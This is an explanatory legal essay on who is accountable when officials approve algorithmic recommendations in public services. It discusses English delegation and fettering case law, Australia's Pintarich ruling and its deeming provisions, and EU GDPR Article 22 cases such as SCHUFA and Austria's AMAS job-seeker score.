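# Human approval of algorithmic recommendations in public services: who is accountable for the decision

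## Why the law expects an identifiable person to decide

Automated decision-making (ADM) in government is the use of software to make or contribute to official decisions about people. Public bodies use it to check benefit claims, sort visa applications, score the risk that a child will come to harm and assess how much care an older person needs. In many cases an official must confirm the software's output before it takes effect, a step called human approval or, more loosely, a "human in the loop". When critics ask who is responsible for such decisions, governments often point to that official. The strength of this answer depends partly on what the official can do in practice and partly on what public law counts as an official decision, a concept much older than the software.

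Suppose a woman who has lost her job claims help with her rent. Software compares her form with tax and bank records, finds a savings account above the limit and recommends refusal. An official opens her file, reads the recommendation and presses a button to approve it, perhaps without knowing that the savings belong to the claimant's mother. The claimant then gets a letter in the department's name. The minister who heads the department has never heard of her, the engineers who built the system never saw her file, and the managers who bought it were thinking about thousands of claims. All of them contributed to the refusal, but it is hard to identify anyone who weighed her case and concluded that she should not have the money.

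The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, reports in *Public law litigation in the automated state* that its register of government automation listed 55 tools by 2025. The charity worries that judges have examined so little of this automation that unlawful practices could become established before anyone tests them in court.

### What the rule of law requires of a refusal

Under the rule of law, officials may use public power only on known legal authority, and for reasons that they can give and the person affected can challenge before an independent body. So a statute must give someone the power to refuse the rent claim, and that person may refuse it only on grounds the statute recognises. In England and Wales, a benefit claimant can usually seek an internal reconsideration and appeal to a tribunal. The last resort is judicial review, in which a court decides whether the decision was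 lawful, not whether it was the best one. The judge considers whether the procedure was unfair, whether the decision-maker exceeded the legal limits of the power, and whether the result was outside the range of reasonable responses.

People arguing about human approval tend to switch between three senses of accountability. In the first, the accountable person is the one with legal authority to refuse a claim with binding effect. In the second, it is the one who must explain the refusal to the claimant, a tribunal or Parliament. In the third, it is the one liable to sanction if the refusal was wrong, whether by losing a job, paying compensation or resigning.

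An official may have full authority to refuse a claim but be unable to explain the figure the algorithm produced, while an engineer who could explain it has no authority over the claim. A court that finds a refusal unlawful will usually set the decision aside rather than take action against the person who made it. Even setting it aside may do little for the person affected. In *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (2023), the legal scholar Paul Daly discusses the algorithm that the exam regulator Ofqual used to grade students in the United Kingdom. He concludes that a student who won in court could have hoped only for a declaration that the regulator had acted unlawfully. Quashing the grade would have done the student no practical good, and no judge was likely to order a university to offer a place.

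Public lawyers assumed that an identifiable person made each official decision, could explain it and could answer for it. Because of this accountable human decision-maker assumption, they seldom had to separate authority, explanation and liability.

### Rules, learned patterns and the official's share of the work

How far software disturbs the assumption depends on how the software works. A rule-based system applies conditions and scores that people set in advance, such as refusing a claim if savings exceed a limit. A machine-learning system derives its own patterns from past data, so it may flag a new claim because it resembles claims that officials refused. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) uses "automated decision-making" for the whole range, down to a simple computerised decision tree. He keeps "AI" for more complex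 systems, including those whose answers even their programmers may not foresee.

In a rule-based system, somebody chose each condition, and anyone with access to the rules can find the one that led to a claim being refused. The typical fault is a rule that misstates the statute or doesn't allow for unusual cases, and the software repeats that fault in every file. A machine-learning system may use far more information about a person, but nobody chose how much each fact should count. Older statistical formulas came with coefficients that an analyst could point to as an explanation, and Sales notes that learning algorithms generally do not. Systems can also be opaque for more ordinary reasons. Suppliers keep code secret to protect their intellectual property, and even a simple program is obscure to an official or judge who cannot read code.

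Systems also differ in how much of the official's work they take over. The New Zealand Law Commission, a state law reform body, defines automated decision-making to include any system that makes a final decision, recommends options to a human, supplies a score or prediction, or filters and triages information beforehand. Only a system that makes the final decision replaces the official. The others assist, though a triage tool that puts a claim in a queue that nobody has time to review may affect the outcome more than an open recommendation does. The commission's list of technologies ranges from if-then rules to agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of actions with limited human supervision.

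### Who may decide: delegation and the Carltona principle

When a statute gives a power to a particular person or body, nobody else may use it without legal authority. Sales gives two reasons for this rule against delegation: otherwise the person Parliament chose would not be making the decision, and could avoid responsibility for it. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a licensing authority had forbidden a cinema to show any film without a certificate from the British Board of Film Censors, a private body. The court struck down the condition because the authority had handed its own decision to an outsider. In *Mills v London County Council* (1925), a similar condition survived because the council had kept the power to consent to a film that the censors had not passed. Having such a power does not mean that a council, or an official reviewing an algorithm's recommendation, will use it.

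Taken literally, the rule against delegation would bring a large department to a halt, since statutes give ministers far more powers than they could exercise in person. The Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). The owners of a factory objected that a civil servant had issued the wartime order to requisition it and that the minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene held that the official's decision was, constitutionally, the minister's own, and that a minister who gave important work to someone too junior would have to answer for it in Parliament. Under the Carltona principle, one person can therefore make a decision for which another is responsible, so the assumption that a single accountable person decides was never quite true of a government department.

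Sales thinks nobody should assume that authority which passes by implication from a minister to an official also passes to an automated system. An express power to delegate to a person may not cover software either. His reason is that legislators very often gave no thought to automated decision-making, even in modern statutes. Lord Greene's reasoning seems to me to support arguments on both sides. A minister can answer to Parliament for a bad choice of software much as for a bad choice of subordinate, but there is no longer a subordinate who took the decision and can describe what he or she was thinking.

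 Lord Greene's reasoning, in short, supports either answer, and no English statute settles the point in general terms.

According to Sales, a public body must first ask whether it has the legal power to decide in this way. If software aids an official who is actively deciding, a human "in the loop", the official is still the one using the power, and Sales thinks legal power may not be a significant issue. It becomes one when the software decides by itself, or when the human is "over the loop", supervising the system without taking part in individual cases. A claimant can then argue that the nature of the decision-making has changed, and a court may have to ask whether there was a "decision" in the legal sense at all. The distinction depends on whether the official actively decides. The official in the rent case is in the loop on the organisation chart, but an official who approves everything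 is hardly more involved in individual cases than a supervisor who never opens a file.

Parliament can remove doubt about the power to automate by legislating, as it has for social security. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. Canada's immigration statute also provides for automation. Daly reads such clauses as a response to the rule against delegation and doubts that they achieve much, because a body allowed to automate must still comply with the rest of administrative law. If the rent claim falls under the 1998 Act, the claimant gains nothing by complaining that a machine refused her, but she can still complain that the department ignored her circumstances or gave her no proper reason.

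### Fettering and the rubber stamp

Many statutes give officials discretion, a legal power to choose between outcomes on the merits of the individual case. Officials fetter that discretion, and act unlawfully, if they close their minds to the case by rigidly applying a policy or someone else's advice. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a ministry that paid grants towards industrial equipment refused them for any item costing less than £25, including a vast number of gas cylinders that a company had bought at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because an authority may follow a rule as long as it remains willing to listen. A rule-based system with a £25 threshold would also have refused the grants, but the company would have had no way to argue for an exception.

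Sales fears that officials with discretionary powers will come to rely unthinkingly on an algorithm's result. He suggests that courts may decide automated decision-making is unsuitable where a power calls for case-by-case judgement or where exceptions are likely. He does not distinguish rule-based programs from statistical models, which fail in different ways. A fixed rule treats everyone above the threshold alike, while a statistical model may distinguish finely between claimants but still miss a fact outside its inputs, such as who owns the savings in a claimant's account. In both cases, the official must be ready to consider what the software left out.

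Some statutory questions also require evaluation, such as whether a person is of good character or a danger to the community. Sales considered AI poorly adapted to these, "certainly at the moment". Better technology would remove that practical concern but not the legal one, because Parliament gave the judgement to a particular person.

Long before officials used software, the courts had held that an official's signature does not make a decision lawful if someone else in effect made it. In *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The housing minister refused permission under a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. Although he had the power to refuse and the refusal was issued in his name, the court quashed it because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. Sales cites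 *Walsh* (1992) as an even clearer example, in which a Home Secretary rubber-stamped the advice of others. Officials may take advice, but must still make the decision themselves. The rent case is like *Lavender* with a program in the agriculture minister's place, at least if the official refuses whenever the program recommends it.

On Sales's account, ADM could be lawful where the human decision-maker can show meaningful oversight of the decision, the authority and competence to change it, and consideration of all the relevant data. An official lacks that authority if the software offers no way to change the result, and lacks the competence if they can change a score but don't understand it. Even an official with both can hardly have considered all the relevant data in two minutes per file. The official must also be able to show that these conditions were met, and a log of approvals is not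 enough because it records only that someone approved each result.

Sales wants agencies to pay attention to the screen officials use and the organisation around it, so that officials know when to override a forecast. Otherwise agencies risk "judgmental atrophy", in which people who could depart from a forecast lose the habit of judging it. He suggests that the safest role for AI in discretionary decisions may be triage, with the software flagging cases for an official to examine in detail.

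Sales also makes a respectable case for relying on algorithms. Human officials can decide on a whim without knowing it, and they cannot check each refusal against thousands of earlier ones. The Supreme Court has held that an applicant may, in certain circumstances, insist that the state follow its own policy on deciding applications, though it has declined to make equal treatment a free-standing principle of administrative law. Software that applies a policy consistently helps the state follow it, so an official who overrides the software's recommendation for no particular reason is also open to legal challenge.

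### What the official weighed, and the reasons

Officials must take account of the matters that a statute makes relevant and ignore those it makes irrelevant. Lord Greene also gave this rule its best-known form, in the *Wednesbury* case. According to Sales, an official using software can break the rule in two ways. The official may let a recommendation displace other relevant matters, or may use an output for a purpose it was not meant to serve, such as treating a score built to select claims for a fraud check as evidence that a claimant is ineligible.

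Drawing on the legal scholar Marion Oswald, Sales would have courts look at whether the official considered:

- how the system's inputs relate to the purpose of the decision
- how accurately the system performs in live use
- how much weight factors outside the algorithm deserve
- how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction

The person who approved the rent refusal has access to hardly any of this information. The agency or its supplier holds the accuracy figures, if anyone has gathered them. Sales suggests that the agency itself may have a duty to inquire into the risk of bias in a system it chooses. But the more a lawful decision depends on such knowledge, the less an approving official can make one alone.

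The duty to give reasons shows the assumption most directly. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though statutes often create one and courts will imply one where fairness requires it. The leading case, *Doody* (1993), concerned prisoners serving life sentences, for whom the Home Secretary set a minimum term. The House of Lords held that he must show "how his mind is working". The phrase presupposes that a mind is at work and that the reasons report what went on in it.

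An official who has only a machine-learning score may be able to say truthfully that "the system rated this claim high-risk", but that doesn't explain the decision. The official could instead search the file for features that would justify a refusal and write those down. That would make a better letter, but the reasons in it might not be the real ones. Courts already distrust reasons that officials supply after a decision, since even an honest official may shape them to meet a challenge. Sales expects judges to be somewhat more accommodating with automated decision-making, because requiring reasons immediately could slow the system down. But he thinks they should take particular care when the official accountable for the system cannot explain its result. Decisions from a well-built rule-based system are easier to explain because it leaves an audit trail, and a claimant can contest a reason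 such as "your savings exceed the limit" by producing her mother's bank statements.

### An unfinished body of law

Sales gave his hedged views in a lecture, and they bind no court. Jennifer Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, found no clear understanding of how English administrative law would apply to machine-learning decisions. The position had changed little by 2025, when the Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* listed as unanswered the basic question of whether a public body may lawfully use automated decision-making to carry out a particular statutory function. The commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, attributed the problem to the fact that "public law developed to ensure the accountability of human officials and not automated systems".

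It also considers judicial review poorly suited to the task, and the procedure supports this view. Judges normally work from written evidence, without hearing witnesses or ordering disclosure of documents. They rely on the authority's duty of candour, which obliges it to explain the relevant facts and its reasoning. A claimant must start promptly, and within three months unless the court extends the time. This works tolerably when an official knows the explanation or it is on file. With software, as Daly points out, much of the relevant information never reached the decision-maker, so it does not reach the court either.

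Sales proposes that the duty of candour should apply before proceedings begin, and that judges should extend time limits more readily and admit more expert evidence. He would also require an authority to explain its system where there are signs of a systemic fault. He is wary of asking courts to judge statistically whether a whole scheme carries too great a risk of unfairness. In an earlier lecture, in August, Sales (2025) argued that no single mechanism is sufficient and that judicial review will probably fill the gaps between regulatory regimes.

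Reform is moving slowly. The Law Commission first suggested ADM as a topic in March 2021 and now thinks a coherent legal framework for it can reasonably be called the most significant current challenge in public law. It plans to start with a scoping phase to establish where public law helps or obstructs ADM and which government systems face legal barriers, then work with departments on particular systems. The outcome could be an overarching legal framework, separate reforms for particular departments, or a guide to best practice.

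The Law Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists the project as one of 20 that the commission was delivering in April 2026. But the project does not appear in the public law progress table in the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), and the commission set no target for publishing anything on it in 2026-27. A related project on internal reconsiderations, which decide many more social security and immigration claims than courts and tribunals do, is paused. New Zealand has no overarching law, standards or guidance on the subject. The New Zealand Law Commission began a similar review, announced in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), and intends to report by mid-2028.

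## Pintarich: when a computer-generated letter is not a decision

Sales warned that automation might force a court to ask whether there had legally been a "decision" at all. Three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia had already faced a version of that question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a dispute about interest on a tax debt. A simple program had filled in a standard letter, without scoring the taxpayer's case or learning from earlier ones. All three judges read the letter as an agreement to waive most of the interest, but two held that there had been no decision to waive it, because no official had reached that conclusion.

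### A letter that nobody read

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late, and in November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a bill for A$1,156,787.72. About $821,000 of this was tax and about $335,000 was the general interest charge, which accrues on unpaid tax. The Commissioner of Taxation may waive all or part of the charge on certain grounds, including special circumstances that make a waiver fair and reasonable. Pintarich's accountant asked for a full waiver.

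The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart with authority to act in the Deputy Commissioner's name. He could lawfully have waived the whole charge, but he believed an internal policy limited him to $75,000. When he and Pintarich spoke by telephone in early December, Celantano noted that he wanted the tax paid in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered being told that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank.

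Celantano keyed some data into a "template bulk issue letter", one of hundreds of templates the office used. The system produced the letter and sent it from another location on 8 December, in the Deputy Commissioner's name. Celantano did not read it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included "an estimated general interest charge (GIC) amount". The figure was only about $17,000 more than the tax, so nearly all the interest appeared to have been waived. The bank relied on the letter to lend Pintarich the money, and he paid on the due date.

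In February Pintarich's accountant asked for an update, and Celantano replied that the office was still reviewing the interest. In May 2015 the office refused a full waiver and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. In August it told Pintarich that it had issued the December letter in error. Celantano later testified that the sentence about interest "shouldn't have been in there" and that he could not explain how it got there.

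After a further application, the office waived part of the charge in May 2016, partly because the letter had led Pintarich to borrow. He asked the court to set that decision aside, arguing that the office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again. Both sides accepted that the 2016 decision would be unlawful if the office had already decided to waive the interest, so the case depended on whether it had made that earlier decision.

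### The majority: an expression without a conclusion

Pintarich lost at first instance in the Federal Court of Australia in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017). Justice Tracey thought the letter more naturally covered the tax and the interest that would build up before the payment date, leaving the older interest for later. On appeal, all three judges disagreed and read it as an offer to settle the whole account, but Pintarich still lost.

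Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority in *Pintarich*, took their test for a decision from *Semunigus* (1999), a refugee case. It requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it in an outward act that makes it final. In *Semunigus*, a tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to staff on the day the applicant's adviser sent in further arguments. No one disputed that he had reached a conclusion, only whether he could still revisit it. The majority acknowledged that the dispute there was different but saw no reason why the test should not apply to a waiver of interest.

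Both sides agreed that the office could waive the interest only by deciding to do so. The letter, on its natural reading, communicated such a decision, so there was an outward act. But Celantano was the only person considering the request, and the trial judge had found that he had not weighed the reasons for a waiver and did not think he had authority to grant one. Pintarich did not challenge those findings. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay, but the majority treated the payment date as a separate matter from the interest. Because he had reached no conclusion about the interest, there was no decision about it, and the office still had the power to make one in 2016.

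The majority accepted that people might think this unfair, and that citizens might be unable to rely on official letters. They answered that the circumstances were "quite unusual" and that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. This gives citizens some protection, but the agency itself will hold most of the evidence. Celantano's notes supported his account, but Pintarich could not have known in December what the officer had considered.

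Pintarich might have done better with a different claim. At the hearing, the judges raised the possibility of arguing contract or estoppel, a doctrine that can hold a party to a statement on which someone else has relied. He then asked to add both arguments, but all three judges refused because the tax office would probably have run its case differently had he raised them at trial. In October 2018, the High Court declined to hear a further appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success, according to Sladen Legal's *Pintarich* (2018).

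### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr agreed that a decision generally involves a mental process and an outward act, but he did not think this usual pattern could settle whether a decision had been made here. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision.

On that approach, Pintarich should have won. Celantano had authority to waive the interest, the office had given him the request, and he meant to create a letter and send it. Pintarich could not have told from the letter that Celantano had intended something else. Kerr compared the case to one in which an officer dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong contents, and signs and sends it without checking. He thought that officer would have made a decision, even if it was the wrong one. The majority's test would seem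 to produce no decision in the dictation case either, so their result depends little on computers.

Kerr gave other examples of decisions that do not depend on what the decision-maker intended. A court order binds the parties until someone corrects it, even if it does not express what the judge meant. A council that grants one of two applications to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day has refused the other, whether or not anyone thought about the refusal. But he accepted that a tax demand from a dog catcher would not be even an apparent decision, because a dog catcher has nothing to do with tax.

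Kerr worried most about officials going back on what they had told citizens. He wrote that it would "turn on its head fundamental principles of administrative law" if an official could disown a letter by pointing to a gap between what he thought and what he sent. This would leave anyone who received an official letter uncertain, along with third parties. Pintarich's bank had lent money after seeing the letter, and the ruling might put the tax office's interests ahead of the bank's. Kerr also found it artificial for the office to stand by the payment date in the letter while disowning the sentence about interest.

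He doubted that such cases would stay unusual as people and automated systems shared more of the decision-making. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". These remarks apply to much more than template letters, and his conclusion does not depend on them.

The dissent would have cost the public roughly $318,000 through a waiver that no official had judged Pintarich to deserve, under a statute that allows a waiver only if the decision-maker is satisfied of certain things. Kerr left room for a remedy, since an agency may in some circumstances treat an earlier decision as legally void because of a serious error and decide again. The tax office had chosen not to argue that. Had it done so, it would have had to identify its error and defend the legal consequences, instead of denying that it had made a decision. That seems a fairer way to deal with the mistake, although Pintarich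 might still have ended up owing the money.

### A refusal by software, and an approval without reading

Suppose the software in the rent case refuses the claim by itself and posts the letter. Under the majority's test, there is an outward act but no mental process, so there is probably no decision and no decision-maker. Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, conclude that such a refusal would probably fall outside the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, the main federal statute for challenging decisions in court. They see a "perverse incentive" for agencies to automate fully to escape review.

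This argument goes further than the majority did. The two judges were asking whether the tax office had used a particular power. They said that earlier cases on what courts can review under the 1977 Act were of limited help, if any, and they accepted that the mental-process test might not suit every issue. The argument would also have a drawback for an agency. If the refusal was not a decision, the rent claim is still undecided, and the claimant could press the department to decide it. In Pintarich, the tax office benefited from not having made a decision because the letter had favoured the citizen.

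Section 75(v) of the Australian constitution provides another route to court, for claims against an "officer of the Commonwealth". Courts have taken that to mean a human being, so a claim against the program would be difficult. Ng and colleagues suggest that a claimant might instead challenge what an officer does in reliance on the program's output, such as deducting money from a pension.

Kerr's approach makes the automated refusal much easier to review. If the department normally refuses claims in this way, and the letter looks like a refusal to any reader, there is a decision. It is less clear who made it. Kerr relied heavily on Celantano's authority and his deliberate use of the template, and a fully automated refusal involves no such officer. The natural candidate is the office-holder named on the letter, but a court would still have to find that the law allowed that person to decide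 through a machine.

If an authorised official clicks "approve" without opening the file, then for Kerr she has still made a decision, and her failure to read the file is a reason to challenge it. The majority's test is harder to apply. Celantano did not know that his letter dealt with the interest, whereas this official knows that she is disposing of a claim, and a court could treat her willingness to accept whatever the software recommends as a conclusion of sorts. If the court required the "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis" that Justice Tracey looked for, her approval would not count as a decision. Ng and colleagues say that a decision made with a computer's help still counts because a human deliberates, but it is doubtful that this official deliberated.

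Courts more commonly accept that the official made a decision and ask how well she made it. The law firm Gadens, reporting a successful court challenge to a minister's decision, quotes the principle that a decision-maker must engage in "an active intellectual process" on each matter the law makes relevant. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Po’oi v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2025), the applicant argued that a minister had in effect handed his power to the person who drafted the submission put before him. In both cases, the applicant accepted that there was a decision and argued that it was flawed, and the English court in *Lavender* also looked for a flaw in a decision. This approach is better for the rent claimant. Otherwise, the less thought the official gave her case, the stronger the department's argument that there was no decision to review.

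Huggins points out in *Addressing Disconnection* that the majority expected a person to actively think about the decision, but that no corresponding rule requires officials to check what a system produces. A letter can therefore lack legal effect because an officer didn't check it, even though the officer breached no specific duty to read it.

### Deeming provisions: a named office-holder

Parliament can pass a deeming provision, a rule that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named office-holder. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, for example, lets the Secretary, who heads the department, arrange to use computer programs "under the Secretary's control" for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions. A decision made by the program "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance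 and Neoliberalism*, found 35 pieces of federal legislation that authorise computer decisions, in fields including migration, citizenship and customs. There is also one in aged care. No such provision was at issue in *Pintarich*.

A deeming provision settles both whether the automated refusal is a decision and whose decision it is, by treating it as a decision of the Secretary. In the explanatory memorandum to the Paid Parental Leave Bill 2010, the government said the purpose of attributing the computer's decision to the Secretary was to ensure that people could seek review of it.

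The deeming provisions may not cover an official who clicks "approve" on a computer's recommendation. In a 2012 memorandum on child support, the government explained that the new provisions were meant only to confirm fully automated decisions, and that no special authority is necessary where an officer makes the final decision with a computer's help. Jobberns and Guihot see no such distinction in the wording of the provisions. But if courts follow the memorandum, the deeming provision will not apply to the click, and the claimant will again have to ask whether the official reached a conclusion. Having an official approve recommendations without reading them could then leave the legal position less certain than full automation would.

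Even where a deeming provision applies, it doesn't mean that anyone considered the case. The Secretary has authority over the refusal but may never have heard of the claimant. If the statute requires the Secretary to be satisfied that something is fair and reasonable, it is uncertain whether the provision also deems the Secretary to have been satisfied. Will Bateman, a legal scholar whom Jobberns and Guihot cite, thinks ordinary principles of interpretation would give these provisions priority where they conflict with public law doctrine. On that view, a refusal might be valid even if nobody considered the case.

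Explanations suffer in the same way. Federal law often entitles people to written reasons, including the findings of fact and the evidence behind them. In *Re Schouten* (2011), a youth allowance case that Ng and colleagues discuss, the department's representative could not tell the tribunal how the system had calculated the applicant's rate, because nobody could reproduce the calculation any longer. The rate was correct, but the tribunal member observed that a citizen who gets no plain explanation cannot challenge the result.

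Tribunals have generally accepted that these provisions work. In *Kampf* (2013), one held that a computer's finding that the applicant was not an Australian resident was a valid decision under section 6A. In a 2014 business-name case, the tribunal's deputy president felt bound to uphold a computer's finding that "Cairnscrete Pumping" was not nearly identical to the registered name "Cairns Concrete Pumping", although he thought the result "quite absurd". Kerr has questioned the purpose of such a review if the human reviewer cannot change an absurd answer. Yet in *Swinburne*, also in 2014, the tribunal set aside another business-name decision after taking its own view of what "nearly identical" meant. Reviewers can correct a computer's decision when the statute lets them consider the question afresh.

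Parliament gave most of these provisions little thought. Jobberns and Guihot found that 13 of the 35 were included in large bills about other things. One senator, debating the child support provisions, admitted to "a gap in my knowledge" about what automated decision-making involved. Only three statutes, all on veterans' compensation, limited what a computer could decide. Under them, a program cannot reject a claim for liability. Parliament debated those limits in 2017, after the Robodebt welfare-debt controversy had begun. The government now plans general legislation on automated decision-making.

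### The ruling since 2018

The tax office had to account for the letter in Parliament soon after the High Court refused the appeal, though this did not change what Pintarich owed. Lian reported in *A bad look* that Senator Eric Abetz told the office's commissioners that people "ought to be able to rely on correspondence that comes out of government departments". According to Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, the office's second commissioner agreed that the episode did not look good and promised steps to make computer-generated letters reliable.

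Scholars have mostly sided with Kerr. Ng and colleagues call his view preferable, and Huggins argues that the majority's idea of a decision no longer fits how agencies work. She also infers from the majority's reasoning that if a power to waive interest requires a mental process, an agency should not exercise it by a fully automated process. She cites *Grass v Slattery* (2018), a later Federal Court ruling, as an example of the judgment's influence on cases with different facts.

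In *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), the Full Federal Court gave more weight to outward conduct. The judges held unanimously that whether an act is a decision under a statute depends largely on its objective character. What the official believed or called the act is relevant but not conclusive, as the law firm Moray & Agnew's *Actions speak louder than intent* explains. This is closer to Kerr's reasoning, but it need not contradict *Pintarich*. An official who is wrong about the legal character of a conclusion has still reached one, whereas Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest.

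## SCHUFA and the Austrian job-centre score: when a recommendation counts as the decision

The Australian judges in *Pintarich* looked for a human conclusion behind an official letter, whereas the test in European data protection law is whether software alone produced the result. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A refusal of help with the rent would meet that threshold, whether the software applied fixed rules or patterns learned from past claims.

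An organisation may still fully automate a decision if it needs the decision for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need legislation, because it has no contract with its claimants and someone who cannot pay the rent cannot freely refuse consent. Where the law allows full automation, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give her side and contest the outcome. She is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

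All of this depends on the word "solely". An agency that has an official approve each refusal can say that a human made the decision, so neither the prohibition nor the safeguards apply. The rent claimant then cannot demand human intervention because, formally, she has already had it. *When Is a Decision Automated?*, a legal article on fundamental rights, argues that the definitions in EU law fit real systems badly because many of these systems assist officials rather than replace them.

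### A credit score that settles the loan

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed the gap in a 2023 case about private lending, *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as *SCHUFA* after the German company that calculated the credit score. SCHUFA assigns a consumer to a group of people with similar characteristics, predicts that she will repay a loan about as reliably as they did, and sells the resulting probability to banks and other businesses.

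A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She took the commissioner to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself was an automated decision.

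SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision, much as governments say that software only informs the official who decides. The CJEU rejected this argument. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The regulation does not define "decision", and the judges thought the word broad enough to cover calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. As for its effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is already an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

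The ruling treats the calculation of the score, rather than the bank's later refusal, as the decision. A bank employee takes part in the refusal, but the calculation is already finished by then, so the employee's involvement cannot make the decision any less automated. The requirement that the decision be "solely" automated is then easy to meet, and the outcome depends almost entirely on how strongly the employee relies on the score.

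The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap. If the score had counted only as a preparatory step, SCHUFA would have made no decision, and OQ could not have asked it for the logic behind the score. The bank might have owed her an explanation, but it generally would not know how the score was produced. The CJEU therefore imposed the legal duties on the body that does know. The same problem arises in public law when the authority that makes a decision cannot explain the recommendation behind it.

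The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if the person affected never invokes it. According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), this settled a dispute among lawyers about whether the article was a ban or only a right that individuals had to assert. In public services, the ruling means a regulator can act against a whole system without waiting for a benefit claimant to discover that a score exists.

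The test has a weakness. The CJEU's conclusion that the score was a decision rests on a factual finding it took from the Wiesbaden court, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, pointed out. The judgment gives no rate of agreement at which reliance becomes strong, and such a rate would be hard to interpret. An official who studies each file and independently agrees with an accurate tool will have the same agreement rate as one who approves everything unread. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what officials do when the tool is wrong.

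### An explanation the person can use

Once a score counts as a decision, the person affected can ask how it came about. The CJEU explained what that right covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the credit agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. In the rent case, that could mean telling the claimant that the software would not have recommended refusal without the savings account.

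*Algorithmic Discrimination in Recruiting*, a compliance guide, reads the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling as meaning that an agency can no longer refuse such a request simply by citing trade secrecy. The agency must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and may still side with the agency. The credit agency CRIF says, in *CRIF verteidigt seine Auskünfte vor dem VwGH mit Baker McKenzie* (2026), that Austria's Supreme Administrative Court confirmed in March 2026 that partial scores and components of a model may stay secret if disclosing them would reveal a protected method. CRIF is describing a case it won, but the outcome it reports is compatible with *Dun & Bradstreet*, because a person can learn what drove her result without seeing the whole model.

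### A score for job-seekers

Two weeks after *SCHUFA*, the Austrian court applied it to job centres. The country's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), had been developing a tool called AMAS since 2016. Its full name, Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem, means a system that assists with judging labour market chances. As the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the Supreme Administrative Court, describes it, AMAS calculated how likely a job-seeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used ten kinds of information:

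- age group, sex and country group
- education, occupation and previous career
- health impairments and care duties
- the regional job market and how long the person's case had been open

The calculation used a regression, a statistical method that estimates from past records how strongly each characteristic is associated with finding work. Nobody at the AMS chose the weights, but an analyst could see them in the model. Being a woman lowered the score, and care duties lowered it only for women. The developers replied that care duties made no statistical difference to men's prospects.

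AMAS sorted people into groups with high, medium and low job prospects. The AMS meant to give the most support to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's Austrian news report *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. People in the low group would have kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures but not to expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's trade news report *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. If AMAS wrongly placed someone in the low group and their adviser did not notice, that person could therefore miss training that would have led to a job.

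Advisers had a much larger role than the official in the rent case. Internal rules required them to use the score as a starting point for an interview, discuss the person's prospects and then choose the group themselves. If the job-seeker disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record the disagreement. AMAS did not include motivation, debts, addiction or housing, and it distinguished only three levels of education, so the interview could reveal much that the score had missed.

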